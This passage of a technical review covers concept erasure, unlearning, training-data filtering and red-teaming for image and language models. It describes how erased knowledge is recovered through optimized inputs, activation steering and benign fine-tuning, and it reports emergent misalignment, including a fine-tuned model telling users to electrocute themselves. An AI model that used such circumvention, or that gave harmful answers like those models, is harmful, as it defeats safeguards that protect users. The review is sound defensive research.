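Researchers have since adapted ESD's formula again, this time for image generators that produce sequences of tokens, as language models do. *Obliviate* (Shakibania, Grebe and colleagues, 2026) reports that direct adaptations fail. An earlier method generated one sequence of image tokens with the concept in the prompt and another with an empty prompt, then compared the predictions at the same position in each. After a few tokens the two sequences show different pictures, so the difference between the predictions no longer isolates the concept. Training on that difference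 ruined the model's images well before it erased the Coca-Cola brand.

Obliviate generates a single sequence $\hat x$ with the concept in the prompt and makes both predictions along it. With $z$ for the network's raw scores over image tokens, the target is

$$z_{\text{target}}=z_{\text{ref}}(\hat x_{<k},\varnothing)-\eta\,\big[z_{\text{ref}}(\hat x_{<k},c)-z_{\text{ref}}(\hat x_{<k},\varnothing)\big]$$

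Two further changes made training work. Each update covers every position in the sequence, which is faster than training on isolated tokens. The model also learns to match the whole target distribution instead of a single best token, because many image tokens are nearly interchangeable.

Shakibania and colleagues argue that methods from language models don't transfer naively to this setting, since an image has thousands of tokens in a two-dimensional layout. Yet their training target is ELM's formula with an empty novice prefix. ELM also trains on the whole distribution and makes its predictions on one shared text, just as ESD compares its two predictions on the same noisy image. The failed translation had dropped this shared input, which both ELM and ESD already used.

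Obliviate cut the rate of detected nudity for the unified model Liquid from 91.6% to 3.2% on Ring-A-Bell, a set of prompts designed to defeat erasure.

### Is the knowledge gone, or does the model avoid it?

Gandikota and colleagues originally wrote that ESD "cannot be circumvented even if a user has access to model weights". Later work, some of it by members of the same team, contradicts this. In *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025) distinguish avoidance from removal. In avoidance, the model can still draw the concept, but the prompt no longer leads it to do so. In removal, the model can hardly draw the concept by any method. They erased ten kinds of object and three art styles from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and measured how often a classifier recognised the concept in the resulting images.

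| Method | Ordinary prompt | Optimized input | Picture begun by the original model | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD-x | 3.6% | 65.9% | 37.8% | 71.3% |
| ESD-u | 1.0% | 31.8% | 32.5% | 70.4% |
| UCE | 4.4% | 71.2% | 42.7% | 75.0% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 0.6% | 1.1% | 52.2% |
| STEREO | 0.0% | 6.3% | 3.2% | 52.8% |

Lower is better except in the last column. All five methods appear to work with an ordinary prompt, but models edited with ESD-x or UCE still produce the concept in about two-thirds of tests with an optimized input. Both methods edit only the layers where the prompt enters, which would explain why another input can get around them. Gradient ascent, which trains the model to get worse at the concept, and STEREO, which trains against inputs that bring it back, resist optimized inputs much better but do more damage to unrelated concepts.

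These probes can overstate how much of a concept remains in the weights, because an optimized input may itself carry information about the concept, and an image started by the original model certainly does. But another probe, which used neither, still found the concept in 30.7% of tests of ESD-x and 1.1% of tests of STEREO. The probes can also understate what remains. A model that has become worse at generating all images will also fail at the erased concept, so some of gradient ascent's apparent success may be general damage.

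For text, Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, give a strict definition of removal. Let $Y$ be the answer to a question that nobody could guess, such as whether an organisation was founded in 1948 or 1949, and $U(\theta)$ the weights after unlearning. The information is gone only if

$$I(U(\theta),Y)=0$$

which means that the weights reveal nothing about which answer was true. This is impossible to measure directly in a large network. Deeb and Roger therefore applied unlearning to a set of independent facts, retrained the model on some of them and tested it on the rest. Since the retraining facts contain no clue to the test facts, any correct answers beyond guesswork must draw on knowledge that was still in the weights.

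The tests covered RMU, training on wrong answers, and a form of gradient ascent, mainly on Llama 3 8B. For facts learned in the original training, retraining brought accuracy back to at least 88% of what the original model reached after the same retraining. That ratio slightly overstates the recovery, because a model can get some answers right by guessing. If the original model scored 80%, a model that knew nothing would score about 25%, giving a ratio of 31%. Even so, most of the knowledge had survived.

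But the ratio stayed below 35% for two of the three methods when the researchers tested made-up birthdays that they had taught the model shortly before unlearning. Tests that use newly taught facts may therefore make unlearning look more thorough than it is for dangerous knowledge, which a model usually picks up in its original training.

Even newly taught facts can be recovered after unlearning. Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, taught two models facts about fictional authors and then used DPO to make them prefer "I don't know". Unlearning acted mainly in the later layers, which turn internal representations into words, and left the early layers largely unchanged. Shifting the internal activations along a single direction restored 50% of the lost knowledge in Qwen2.5-7B and 90% in Gemma2-9B. This weakness resembles that of ESD-x, except that the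 edit is at the network's output instead of its input.

Erased knowledge can also return by accident. Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, made a model forget the names of fictional authors and then fine-tuned it on harmless questions. Questions with the same wording about different authors restored the names much more effectively than other questions about the same authors, which had little effect. When gradient ascent had been used to make the model forget, the same-wording questions restored names within a few updates. A developer who adapts an unlearned model to a new task could therefore undo the unlearning without training on the dangerous subject.

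Deeb and Roger did not test ELM, which differs in relevant ways from the methods that failed. It changes early layers, and it trains the model towards a specific alternative distribution instead of simply away from the old one. Its near-chance results on the internal classifiers are encouraging, but RMU also scored near chance on that test, and Deeb and Roger recovered most of what RMU had hidden. ELM's score of 33.3 is good evidence that the model no longer answers such questions normally, but much weaker evidence that the knowledge is gone.

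### Concepts that overlap

More robust erasure seems to do more collateral damage, and current methods may be only part of the reason. In *You Can't Have It Both Ways*, Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues (2026) attribute this tradeoff to overlap between concepts inside the model. They record the activations that prompts for a concept produce in one cross-attention layer, and treat those activations as a region of space. The overlap $\kappa$ is the share of the target concept's region that other concepts also occupy. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, they estimate $\kappa$ at 0.89 for "dog", which overlaps with "puppy" and "labrador", and at 0.27 for "castle".

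Suppose erasure leaves at most a probability $\varepsilon$ of drawing the concept from any prompt. The average shift $\gamma$ in the activations of other concepts then satisfies

$$\gamma\ge\frac{\kappa\,(1-\varepsilon)}{L}$$

where $L$ limits how much the probability of drawing a concept can change when activations shift by a given amount. The argument is that erasure has to move every activation in the target's region by at least $(1-\varepsilon)/L$, and a fraction $\kappa$ of that region belongs to other concepts too. For equally thorough erasure, the minimum damage for "dog" would be 3.3 times that for "castle".

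STEREO's measurements come remarkably close to this. Its average shift in the activations of neighbouring concepts was 257.0 after erasing "dog" and 75.9 after erasing "castle", a ratio of 3.4. Accuracy on neighbouring concepts, relative to the original model's, fell to 2% for "dog" and 32% for "castle". Across thirteen methods, none averaged both more than 90% erasure and more than 80% preservation of neighbours:

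| Method | Erasure with direct prompts | Neighbours preserved |
|---|---|---|
| UCE | 80.6% | 88.6% |
| ESD | 80.7% | 80.6% |
| TRUST | 94.2% | 76.4% |
| STEREO | 99.8% | 18.0% |

The trade-off is well supported, but the theorem is less general than its title suggests. It assumes that an edit can't change what the model generates without changing the activations in the chosen layer. An edit that acts only after that layer could break this assumption. Converting a share of the target's region into a share of other concepts' prompts requires a further assumption about how those prompts are distributed. The overlap also depends on when it is measured. For "castle", it is 0.27 halfway through generation but 0.77 at step 10 of 50, and the higher value would not closely match STEREO's damage. Wang and colleagues rely on the ranking of concepts, which is more stable than the values.

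The pattern partly extends to newer models. On SDXL, ESD did more damage to neighbours when the overlap was larger, though the test covered only three concepts. On FLUX, erasing a concept with ESD preserved 36% to 41% of the accuracy on its neighbours and at least 95% on unrelated concepts. The overlap measure doesn't work on FLUX's architecture, so the FLUX result confirms that the damage is selective but doesn't test the formula. All the erased concepts were objects, and the results may not hold for nudity or violence.

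Existing methods may also fall short of any limit on how well a model can erase one concept while preserving others. Pham and colleagues argue that a single keyword describes a concept badly. After "Barack Obama" is erased, the prompt "the first Black U.S. president" can still produce him, while erasing "man" also harms "woman". They add varied contexts to the training prompts. For example, they pair the named person waving with an anonymous man waving in the same scene. This improved both erasure and the preservation of other concepts, which would be impossible if the earlier methods had already reached the limit.

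Yoon and colleagues found a similar remedy for text. Paraphrasing the questions before unlearning made forgotten names less likely to return and reduced the loss of other abilities. Overlap is also a problem in text, since ELM slightly lowers scores on harmless subjects close to the erased ones.

### Erasure in video

Most video generators also begin with a text encoder. *Unlearning Concepts from Text-to-Video Diffusion Models* (2024) erases a concept from an image generator's text encoder and reuses that encoder in a video generator. The learned change itself carries over because both generators use the same text encoder. The erasure takes about 100 seconds on an ordinary graphics card, but erasing "Eiffel Tower" also made prompts for "Tokyo Tower" produce something like a generic building.

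Facchiano, Saravalle and colleagues (2025), in *Video Unlearning via Low-Rank Refusal Vector*, instead borrow from research on language models, which had found a single direction in the activations that governs whether a chatbot refuses a request. They write five pairs of prompts that differ only in the unwanted concept, such as a naked woman and a woman. The average difference between the activations for the unsafe and safe prompts gives a direction $r$. Removing that direction from the input of a layer with weights $W$ is equivalent to changing the weights once:

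$$\tilde W=W\left(I-\lambda\,\frac{r\,r^{\top}}{\lVert r\rVert^2}\right)$$

With $\lambda=1$, the layer no longer responds to anything along $r$, and its response to activations at right angles to $r$ is unchanged. But the direction for pornography may overlap with the one for "woman", so the full method first uses neutral prompts to find a small set of directions specific to the concept.

The name "refusal vector" is misleading for video, because the model doesn't refuse anything and $r$ represents the concept that the edit removes. The technique of finding a direction by comparing pairs of prompts is the part that transferred from language models.

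In tests with two open video models and two benchmarks, the refusal vector reduced unsafe videos by averages of 36.3% and 58.2%. It did less well in a later paper, *FADE* (Li, Deng and colleagues, 2026), where the task was to erase sixteen concepts at once from the small Wan2.1 model. A classifier still recognised the erased objects 60.1% of the time, compared with 77.8% for the unedited model. The rate was 15.5% with VideoEraser, which changes the prompt's vectors and steers the denoising, and 4.9% with FADE. Erasing sixteen concepts is harder than erasing a single one, which is what Facchiano and colleagues designed the refusal vector to do.

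FADE addresses a failure that can't occur in still images, where an erased concept reappears for a few frames in the middle of a clip. If a parachute is fully visible in 4 of 81 frames, its average visibility over the clip is only 4.9%, but anyone watching will see it. Li and colleagues therefore also measure the gap between the worst frame and the average.

The method starts with a UCE-style edit of the weights, then trains a small add-on for each concept, using ESD's target plus an extra penalty on the frames where the concept shows most. The strength of each add-on can vary from frame to frame. Removing this frame-by-frame control barely changed the average but tripled the gap.

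## Filtering the training data, and what later fine-tuning undoes

Erasure often leaves the unwanted material in the weights, so developers may prefer to keep it out of the training data. Two recent projects tested this by training models from scratch, one on filtered text and the other on filtered images, and got quite different results.

### Text: a model without the dangerous knowledge

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter language models on 550 billion tokens, with and without text related to biological threats. Their filter first searches each document for terms from a blocklist, which a language model compiled from 24,453 documents on the subject. About 92% of the training documents pass this check without further review. A small classifier can then screen the rest for documents to discard. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation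 used for training.

The strictest version skips the classifier and discards every document the blocklist flags. This removed 8.4% of the documents in the main training phase and 9.4% in a shorter final phase. Much of this was presumably harmless biology, but O'Brien and colleagues chose to remove too much rather than too little.

They tested the models on the biology questions from WMDP, the benchmark used to evaluate ELM in the previous section. Always choosing the longest of the four answers scores 46% on this test, so they dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version in which the model scores each answer separately, without being shown the others. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version. They also scored below the unfiltered model on the multiple-choice version, but circuit breaking, which trains a finished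 model to scramble its internal activations on dangerous text, lowered the score further. Filtering caused no measurable loss of knowledge outside biology.

The main advantage of filtering was that it made the removed knowledge harder to put back. The researchers fine-tuned the filtered models for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of the kind of text that the filter had removed, and the models showed substantial resistance throughout. Earlier safeguards usually fail within a few hundred steps. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that the attack is still modest in absolute terms, since it took about 17 hours on two GPUs. They think that good training data may be harder for an attacker to obtain than computing power. For example, creating the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000.

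Filtering doesn't stop a model from using information in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when the prompt included the abstract. Circuit breaking made the models much worse at this, so the two methods complement each other. No combination of defences withstood fine-tuning followed by a prompt containing the answer.

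### Images: unsafe outputs without unsafe training images

For *No Safe Dose* (2026), Friedrich, Helff and colleagues trained flow-matching image generators with 1.2 billion parameters on datasets that varied in size and share of unsafe images. LlavaGuard, a vision-language model that classifies images by safety, labelled 96,000 of the 7.9 million images as unsafe. Its categories include nudity, violence, hate, weapons and self-harm. Each model generated 10,000 images, 9,000 of them from prompts designed to elicit unsafe content, and LlavaGuard classified these images too.

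| Training images | Unsafe share of training images | Unsafe share of outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 7.9 million | 0% | 16.6% |
| 7.9 million | 1.2% | 20.6% |
| 1.0 million | 1.2% | 21.5% |
| 8.2 million | 5.0% | 25.5% |
| 8.6 million | 9.6% | 26.4% |
| 1.0 million | 9.6% | 26.2% |

The second and last rows use the same 96,000 unsafe images, but the model trained on the smaller set was less safe, so the proportion of unsafe images mattered more than their number. Removing them from the full set cut unsafe outputs by about a fifth, with no measurable loss of image quality. With ordinary prompts, about 1% of outputs were unsafe, whatever the training set.

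Chance variation between training runs can obscure the smaller gaps. Over five runs each, the average was 17.7% with no unsafe training images and 21.8% when 1.2% of the training images were unsafe, but individual runs with no unsafe images averaged from 14.5% to 19.3%. The first row of the published results grid repeats the first column for both models, which looks like a copying error, so the exact spread is uncertain.

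It is more surprising that the rate was still 16.6% after LlavaGuard had removed every image it flagged as unsafe. LlavaGuard may have missed some, since at least two of three other safety classifiers flagged 1.0% of the remaining images, almost as large a share as LlavaGuard had removed. Friedrich and colleagues consider this far too little to explain the result, but their own experiment shows that 1.2% of unsafe images can add four percentage points. Their stronger evidence is that training on just the images all four classifiers called safe lowered the rate only to 13.6%.

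The training images were also synthetic, made by other image generators. Training on 1.5 million real web images filtered with LlavaGuard raised the rate to 23.1%.

The text encoder accounts for part of the remainder, because it was already trained and the filter had no effect on what it had learned. The rate of unsafe outputs was 16.6% with the default encoder, T5-Gemma, 14.7% with CLIP, and 9.6% with SafeCLIP, a version of CLIP retrained to remove unsafe concepts. The fairest comparison, between the two CLIP encoders, suggests that the safety retraining removed about a third of the unsafe outputs.

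Friedrich and colleagues also looked for a single direction in T5-Gemma's vectors that separated unsafe prompts from safe ones. Removing it changed the rate from 15.6% to 16.8%, which is within the margin of error. They conclude that the remaining problem lies mainly in the image network, which can compose unsafe pictures from individually safe ones. But this test rules out only a single direction, and the encoder could carry the same information in a more complicated form.

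### Do harmless parts explain the difference?

This suggests an explanation for why filtering worked better on text. An image generator that has seen people, knives and red paint can combine them into a violent scene, but a language model can't work out the details of a laboratory technique from ordinary prose. Friedrich and colleagues reached their version of this explanation by ruling out alternatives and didn't test it directly. Other filtering experiments suggest that recombination does matter, but that the cases don't divide into images and text.

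Filtering can work very well on images. In *Pristine Models*, Sundara Rajan, Singh and colleagues (2026) trained image generators of two architectures on ImageNet, a collection of about a million images sorted into 1,000 classes. They kept 131 dog-related classes and removed the other 869. The filtered generators drew a removed class 0% to 2% of the time when prompted for it, compared with 56% to 67% for generators trained on everything. Describing the object without naming it, as in "a small red beetle with black spots" for a ladybird, raised the rate only to 2.8% in one of the architectures.

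A generator trained only on dogs has learned little that would help it draw a garbage truck, so this is an easy case for filtering. The same researchers also ran a harder test on CC12M, a varied set of images from the web. They removed about 38% of the images, covering eleven categories that included weapons, copyrighted characters and some harmless objects. The filtered generator still drew the requested concept in 5.9% of attempts, compared with 56.4% without filtering. That is a much larger reduction than Friedrich and colleagues achieved, even though the remaining images covered a wide range of subjects.

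One likely reason is that the two filters removed different things. Sundara Rajan and colleagues removed every image labelled as containing the concept. LlavaGuard removes images that break a safety policy, so harmless pictures of knives or bare shoulders may stay in the training set. The results by category partly fit this explanation. When the share of unsafe training images rose from zero to 9.6%, the share of outputs flagged for nudity rose from 2.7% to 5.1%, but the share flagged for weapons or drugs rose only from 2.9% to 3.7%.

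Text filtering also fails for some kinds of content. O'Brien and colleagues discuss earlier models trained on text without toxic or other harmful material, which were sometimes easier to jailbreak than unfiltered ones. When they tested some of these models, filtering didn't consistently help against fine-tuning either. They suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as willingness to help with a harmful request or rudeness, which can be expressed in ordinary words.

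Whether filtering works may depend on how much of the unwanted output the model can assemble from the remaining training data. A copyrighted cartoon character resembles a technical fact because its details are arbitrary and hard to guess. A violent scene is more like an insult, which the model may be able to assemble from other data. This is still a hypothesis, since nobody has applied comparable filters to both kinds of content in both language models and image generators.

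An adversarial image prompt often describes the unwanted picture, much like the biology questions that included the answer in the text. Filtered language models also did well on those questions. Comparing unsafe images with biology questions answered from memory therefore exaggerates the difference between image generators and language models.

Several other differences limit the comparison:

| | *Deep Ignorance* | *No Safe Dose* |
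|---|---|---|
| Data removed | 8–9% of documents with the strict filter | 1.2% of images with the standard filter |
| Unwanted content | Specialised biology | Nine broad categories |
| Model size | 6.9 billion parameters | 1.2 billion, plus an unfiltered text encoder |
| Measure | Accuracy on questions, with a known chance level | Share of images flagged by a classifier |

For image generators, model size may matter least, because a model three times as large, also trained without unsafe images, had almost the same rate of unsafe outputs, 16.3%. The choice of classifier matters more. For the same model trained without unsafe images, the four classifiers' estimates ranged from 9.2% to 19.3%.

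Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* that current filtering gives limited protection against such material in closed models and none in open-weight ones.

### Learning from unsafe images without keeping the unsafe concept

Friedrich and colleagues measured no harm from removing 1.2% of the images, but removing 38% could lose much more useful information. A photograph of a rifle on sand, for example, also contains information about light, shadow and texture. Pristine Models, the design from Sundara Rajan and colleagues, is meant to keep that information by training on everything and storing the restricted concepts in a part of the network that developers can detach.

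The design splits each attention layer into branches with separate weights. A language model also splits the prompt. "A dark assault rifle resting on sand" becomes "an assault rifle", which goes to the unsafe branch, and "a dark object resting on sand", which goes to a shared branch. On ImageNet, safe images use a third branch for the identity of the object. The network adds the output of the shared branch to that of whichever other branch is active:

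$$x\leftarrow x+\Delta x_{\text{shared}}+\Delta x_{\text{safe or unsafe}}$$

After training, developers discard the unsafe branch. On ImageNet, the resulting generators almost never drew the removed classes when tests named them, about as rarely as generators trained on filtered data. Their image quality was much closer than the filtered generators' to that of generators trained on everything. The shared branch also passed on some useful knowledge. Materials such as bronze were rare in the dog pictures but common elsewhere, and the generator drew dogs in these materials more convincingly than one trained only on dogs.

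The CC12M results show a less favourable trade-off. The two quality columns are benchmark scores on safe prompts:

| Training method | Restricted concept drawn | DPG-Bench | PRISM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| All data | 56.4% | 84.21 | 5.59 |
| Safe data only | 5.9% | 79.30 | 4.79 |
| All data, then branch removed | 13.3% | 82.31 | 5.02 |

With the branch removed, the model recovered about 60% of the quality lost to filtering on one benchmark and 30% on the other, but it drew restricted concepts more than twice as often as the filtered model. Some of the unsafe knowledge evidently ends up in the shared weights. That may be acceptable for a cartoon character, but a developer would probably prefer the filtered model for more dangerous content. The main experiments test the generator only with prompts, so they don't show how easily fine-tuning could restore the missing concepts.

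### What harmless fine-tuning undoes

People who fine-tune a model often don't intend to weaken its safeguards. A company might fine-tune a chatbot on its own documents, or an artist an image generator on a particular style. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier work showing that fine-tuning a language model on even harmless data can make it less likely to refuse dangerous requests.

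O'Brien and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning their models on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Circuit breaking rapidly stopped working, although the articles had nothing to do with biological threats. The filtered models' scores on the biology questions didn't change.

Image generators with safeguards added after training have the same weakness. In *Safety Alignment Backfires*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2024) used the erasure method ESD to suppress nudity in an image generator, then fine-tuned it on Pokémon pictures. They carried out each step either by updating all the weights or by training a LoRA, a small add-on that leaves the original weights unchanged. The last two columns give the share of test images that a classifier flagged as sexual or otherwise unsafe.

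| Erasure | Fine-tuning | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full weights | Full weights | 9.2% | 13.6% |
| Full weights | LoRA | 9.2% | 8.9% |
| LoRA | LoRA | 3.9% | 20.0% |

Unsafe images became more common early in the fine-tuning, before the pictures took on the Pokémon style. To see what the fine-tuning had learned, Kim and colleagues subtracted the add-on in the last row from the original, unprotected generator. This reduced nudity, so the add-on must have been making nudity more likely, even though the Pokémon pictures contained none. Fine-tuning had partly learned the reverse of the safety edit. To avoid this, they detach the safety add-on, fine-tune the model without it, and reattach it afterwards.

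*SPQR* (Alam, Saadi and colleagues, 2025) tested a wider range of erasure methods on older and newer versions of Stable Diffusion and on FLUX, and found that they often broke down. Image quality stayed high, so a developer could easily miss the loss of safety. For most of the more robust methods, fine-tuning with LoRA did less damage than changing all the weights. The last row of the table above is a different case, because the safeguard there was itself an add-on. When Kim and colleagues had erased nudity from the full weights, LoRA fine-tuning did little harm in their test too.

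Fine-tuning also made a filtered image generator less safe, although it had no safety edit to reverse. Friedrich and colleagues fine-tuned their models on about 3,000 attractive images, all of which the four classifiers had labelled safe. The rate of unsafe outputs rose from 16.6% to 25.3% for the model trained without unsafe images, and from 20.6% to 26.6% for the model trained on the original data, which contained 1.2% unsafe images. Fine-tuning therefore reduced the benefit of filtering from 4 points to 1.3, which is less than the variation between training runs.

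The original schedule repeated each image about 1,600 times, and in a later experiment with SafeCLIP, that schedule damaged the pictures in ways that triggered the classifier. But with T5-Gemma, a run one-twentieth as long produced the same 8.7-point rise, so damaged pictures probably don't explain the result. With SafeCLIP, the shorter run raised the rate from 9.2% to 18.6%, about six points below the T5-Gemma model's rate after the same fine-tuning.

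Friedrich and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning on attractive images makes the generator more capable and realistic in general, which also improves its unsafe images. That would also explain why fine-tuning on WikiText did no harm to the filtered language models. Wikipedia text doesn't supply the missing facts about pathogens, but a general gain in drawing ability may be enough to improve a violent picture. If so, reattaching a safety add-on would not address the cause, and developers would need to test safety again after every round of fine-tuning.

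### Does narrow fine-tuning make image generators broadly misaligned?

Fine-tuning can also introduce new bad behaviour. In the best-known example, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o only on insecure code, and it began giving harmful answers to unrelated questions, such as telling users to electrocute themselves. Domingues and colleagues define this effect, called emergent misalignment, as harmful behaviour that fine-tuning causes outside the subject of the training data and that a general loss of ability doesn't explain.

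The effect varies widely between experiments. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model gave misaligned answers 18% to 39% of the time after fine-tuning on narrow sets of harmful text, compared with 6% for the version fine-tuned on insecure code. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reproduced the effect in GPT-4o but in only 2 of 12 open models.

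Some of the variation comes from the data and the measurements. *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (2026) reports misaligned answers at rates of 5.9% after training on harmless aesthetic preferences and 4.5% after training on toilet humour. These rates are similar to some results from training on deliberately bad code. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that a difference in answer length explained most of the effect when a few good examples seemed to remove the misalignment almost at once.

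*Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo et al., 2026) offers one explanation for why the behaviour spreads. The paper reports that a model can learn to misbehave only on the narrow task, but that general misalignment fits the training data better and is more stable. Researchers still disagree about the cause.

No published study appears to have tested for emergent misalignment in image generators. *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (Gulati and Raval, 2026) comes closest. It fine-tuned Gemma3-4B on narrow sets of harmful data, and the model's misalignment score was then 70.7 in tests that included images and 41.2 in text-only tests. Gemma3-4B takes in images but produces only text. The result therefore shows that the problem can extend to visual prompts, but not that an image generator would produce harmful pictures.

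The fine-tuning experiments on image generators don't settle the question either, because they used harmless training images and mostly tested whether the models would again produce content that safeguards had suppressed or that the prompts requested. Emergent misalignment would mean that training on one narrow kind of bad image made a generator add harmful content to its images for unrelated, innocent prompts. The closest evidence comes from *No Safe Dose*, whose models produced unsafe images for only about 1% of ordinary prompts, even when nearly 10% of their training data was unsafe. This is mildly reassuring, but those models were trained from the start on unsafe images mixed with millions of safe ones, which is very different from fine-tuning a finished model on a narrow set.

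## Red-teaming the text and image output of the same model

Friedrich and colleagues used prompts to elicit unsafe pictures, which is a simple form of red-teaming. If a product generates both text and pictures, testers can ask it for harmful material in each form and see which kind of request succeeds more often.

### What carries over from text

A red team first decides which harms count. It then writes harmful requests, or has a language model generate them, and sends them to the system. It judges each output and reports an attack success rate. A benchmark fixes the requests in advance so that every system gets the same test. The probes of erased concepts described earlier are also red-teaming, but they test the network instead of a whole product.

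Most of this procedure works for images with small changes. The list of harms needs additions, such as the misuse of a person's face or a company's logo. Refusals also look different. A chatbot usually refuses with a phrase like "I'm sorry", which software can search for, while a blocked image request often returns an error message or nothing.

To judge images, testers now mostly use multimodal language models, which can compare a picture with a written safety policy. For video, they often show the judging model a few sampled frames. The measured failure rate is only as accurate as the judging model, so testers need to compare its judgments with human ones.

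The success rate also depends on whether testers divide by all requests or only by the pictures produced. If a product refuses 90 of 100 requests and 5 of the other 10 produce harmful pictures, the rate is 5% of requests but 50% of pictures. A test made up only of harmful requests also can't detect excessive caution, because a product that refused everything would score a perfect 0%.

### The same products tested in seven ways

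*UniSAFE* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of 6,802 cases covering seven combinations of input and output. The cases are based on short descriptions of harmful results, 781 for images and 1,226 for text. Each image description became four cases: a written request, an edit to an existing picture, a combination of two pictures, and a four-turn conversation. Each text description became three: a written request, a request inside a picture, and a picture with a question. Gemini 2.5 Pro generated most of this material, and at least two experts checked each scenario.

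Three models then judged the outputs: Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 nano and Qwen2.5-VL-72B. Each gave a yes-or-no verdict on whether the output was harmful and a risk rating, from 0 for a refusal and 1 for a harmless output up to 3 for serious harm. The attack success rate averages the three judges' verdicts and gives every category of harm equal weight. These are the rates for two commercial products and OmniGen2, an open model that supports all seven tasks:

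| Input and output | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 | OmniGen2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text to text | 6.2% | 36.4% | 44.3% |
| Image to text | 5.5% | 26.5% | 32.8% |
| Image and text to text | 12.7% | 36.0% | 34.6% |
| Text to image | 26.4% | 44.0% | 55.8% |
| Image editing | 29.0% | 51.6% | 44.9% |
| Image composition | 34.8% | 43.5% | 26.1% |
| Four-turn editing | 31.3% | 53.9% | 17.4% |

For GPT-5, written requests for harmful images succeeded about four times as often as requests for harmful text. Lee and colleagues conclude that safety training protects text output better than image output in nearly all the models they tested.

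### How much of the gap is real

The text and image outputs being compared may not come from the same model. The name Gemini 2.5 covers two models, Gemini 2.5 Pro for text and Gemini 2.5 Flash Image for pictures. GPT-5 handled both kinds of request through one interface, but that doesn't establish that the same weights produced both outputs.

The text and image requests also have separate targets, and only some of their categories match. Malicious code, privacy and financial scams appear only in the text tests, while copyright and the use of someone's likeness appear only in the image tests. A product could do better on text because its developer worked harder on malicious code than on copyright. But the written image requests state the harmful content more openly than the text requests do, which should make them easier to recognise, and GPT-5 did worse on them.

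The open models offer a rough check on how much the test itself contributes to the gap between image and text success rates. Lee and colleagues found no refusals or working safety filters in any of them. The ten that could produce both text and images from a written request had an average success rate of 60% for images and 45% for text. In the unified model Janus-Pro, the rates were 64.1% and 50.3%. Because none of the models refused, these differences must come from the choice of targets, the judges' standards or the models' differing ability at the two tasks. The same factors could account for part of GPT-5's gap.

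The judges also disagree about Gemini. Here are the rates for written requests, broken down by judge:

| Judge | GPT-5, text | GPT-5, image | Gemini, text | Gemini, image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.1% | 27.3% | 22.6% | 45.4% |
| GPT-5 nano | 12.3% | 28.5% | 52.3% | 48.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 4.2% | 23.4% | 34.3% | 37.7% |

All three judges rated GPT-5's image output much less safe than its text. For Gemini, nearly the whole gap between image and text safety comes from the ratings by Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was judging its own text. GPT-5 nano rated Gemini's text slightly less safe than its images.

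Human ratings give some reason to doubt that judge. Three annotators rated a subset of outputs on the same risk scale and gave Gemini's text an average of 1.69, compared with 1.18 from Gemini 2.5 Pro. The averages for Gemini's images were much closer, at 1.42 from the annotators and 1.31 from Gemini 2.5 Pro. The annotators therefore rated Gemini's text as riskier than its images. However, the scale counts a refusal as 0 and a harmless answer as 1, so a product that refuses fewer text requests gets a higher average even if it does no more harm.

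Lee and colleagues report a correlation of 0.962 between the human ratings and the three judges' combined ratings, calculated across 20 averages, one for each pairing of product and task. This shows that the judges ranked the pairings in roughly the same order as the human raters did, but not that they agree with people about individual outputs or the overall level of risk. GPT-5's gap is therefore probably real, though its size is uncertain. The evidence for a gap in Gemini is weak.

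### Refusals by the model and by the system around it

Lee and colleagues also recorded how the two commercial products refused requests. In a model-level refusal, the model writes that it won't help. In a system-level refusal, the product blocks the request and returns an error or no output. On text requests, GPT-5's refusals were mostly model-level, and Gemini's were mostly system-level. On image tasks, every refusal by either product was system-level.

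This fits the way developers assemble image products, and it suggests why a chatbot's training might not prevent harmful images. GPT-5 has evidently learned to decline many harmful requests in words, but in these tests it never did so when asked for an image. Testing from outside the system is limited, however, because an error message doesn't show whether the generator would have produced anything harmful if the request had gone through.

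A developer can examine an image generator and its filters separately. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) gives results for 3,112 prompts designed to elicit images that break the company's policies, and reports what the generator produced separately from what the filters caught. It also tests a "thinking" mode, which reasons and can search the web before generating an image.

| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
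|---|---|---|
| Generated images that broke the policy | 22.0% | 6.7% |
| Share of those images that the filters caught | 96.1% | 87.5% |
| Harmful images left, as a share of all images | 0.9% | 0.8% |

In standard mode, the generator alone would have shown users about 25 times as many harmful images as the complete product. The complete product is almost equally safe in both modes, but thinking mode generates fewer harmful images to begin with. OpenAI attributes this to Safe Completions, which trains the model to turn a harmful request into a safe one. OpenAI had earlier used this approach for GPT-5's text answers, so a safety method from text does seem to have made the images safer here. It may work through the text that the model reasons in before drawing, but the card doesn't separate that effect from any change in the image generator itself.

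UniSAFE would count such an image as a harmless output, so a low refusal rate doesn't by itself mean a model lacks safety training. The result is similar to AlignGuard's finding that a safe scene was a better training target than a visual refusal.

The filters caught a smaller share of the harmful images in thinking mode. One likely reason is that the model had already changed the obvious cases, leaving the ones that are harder to recognise. A safeguard's catch rate can therefore fall when another safeguard improves, even if the product is no less safe.

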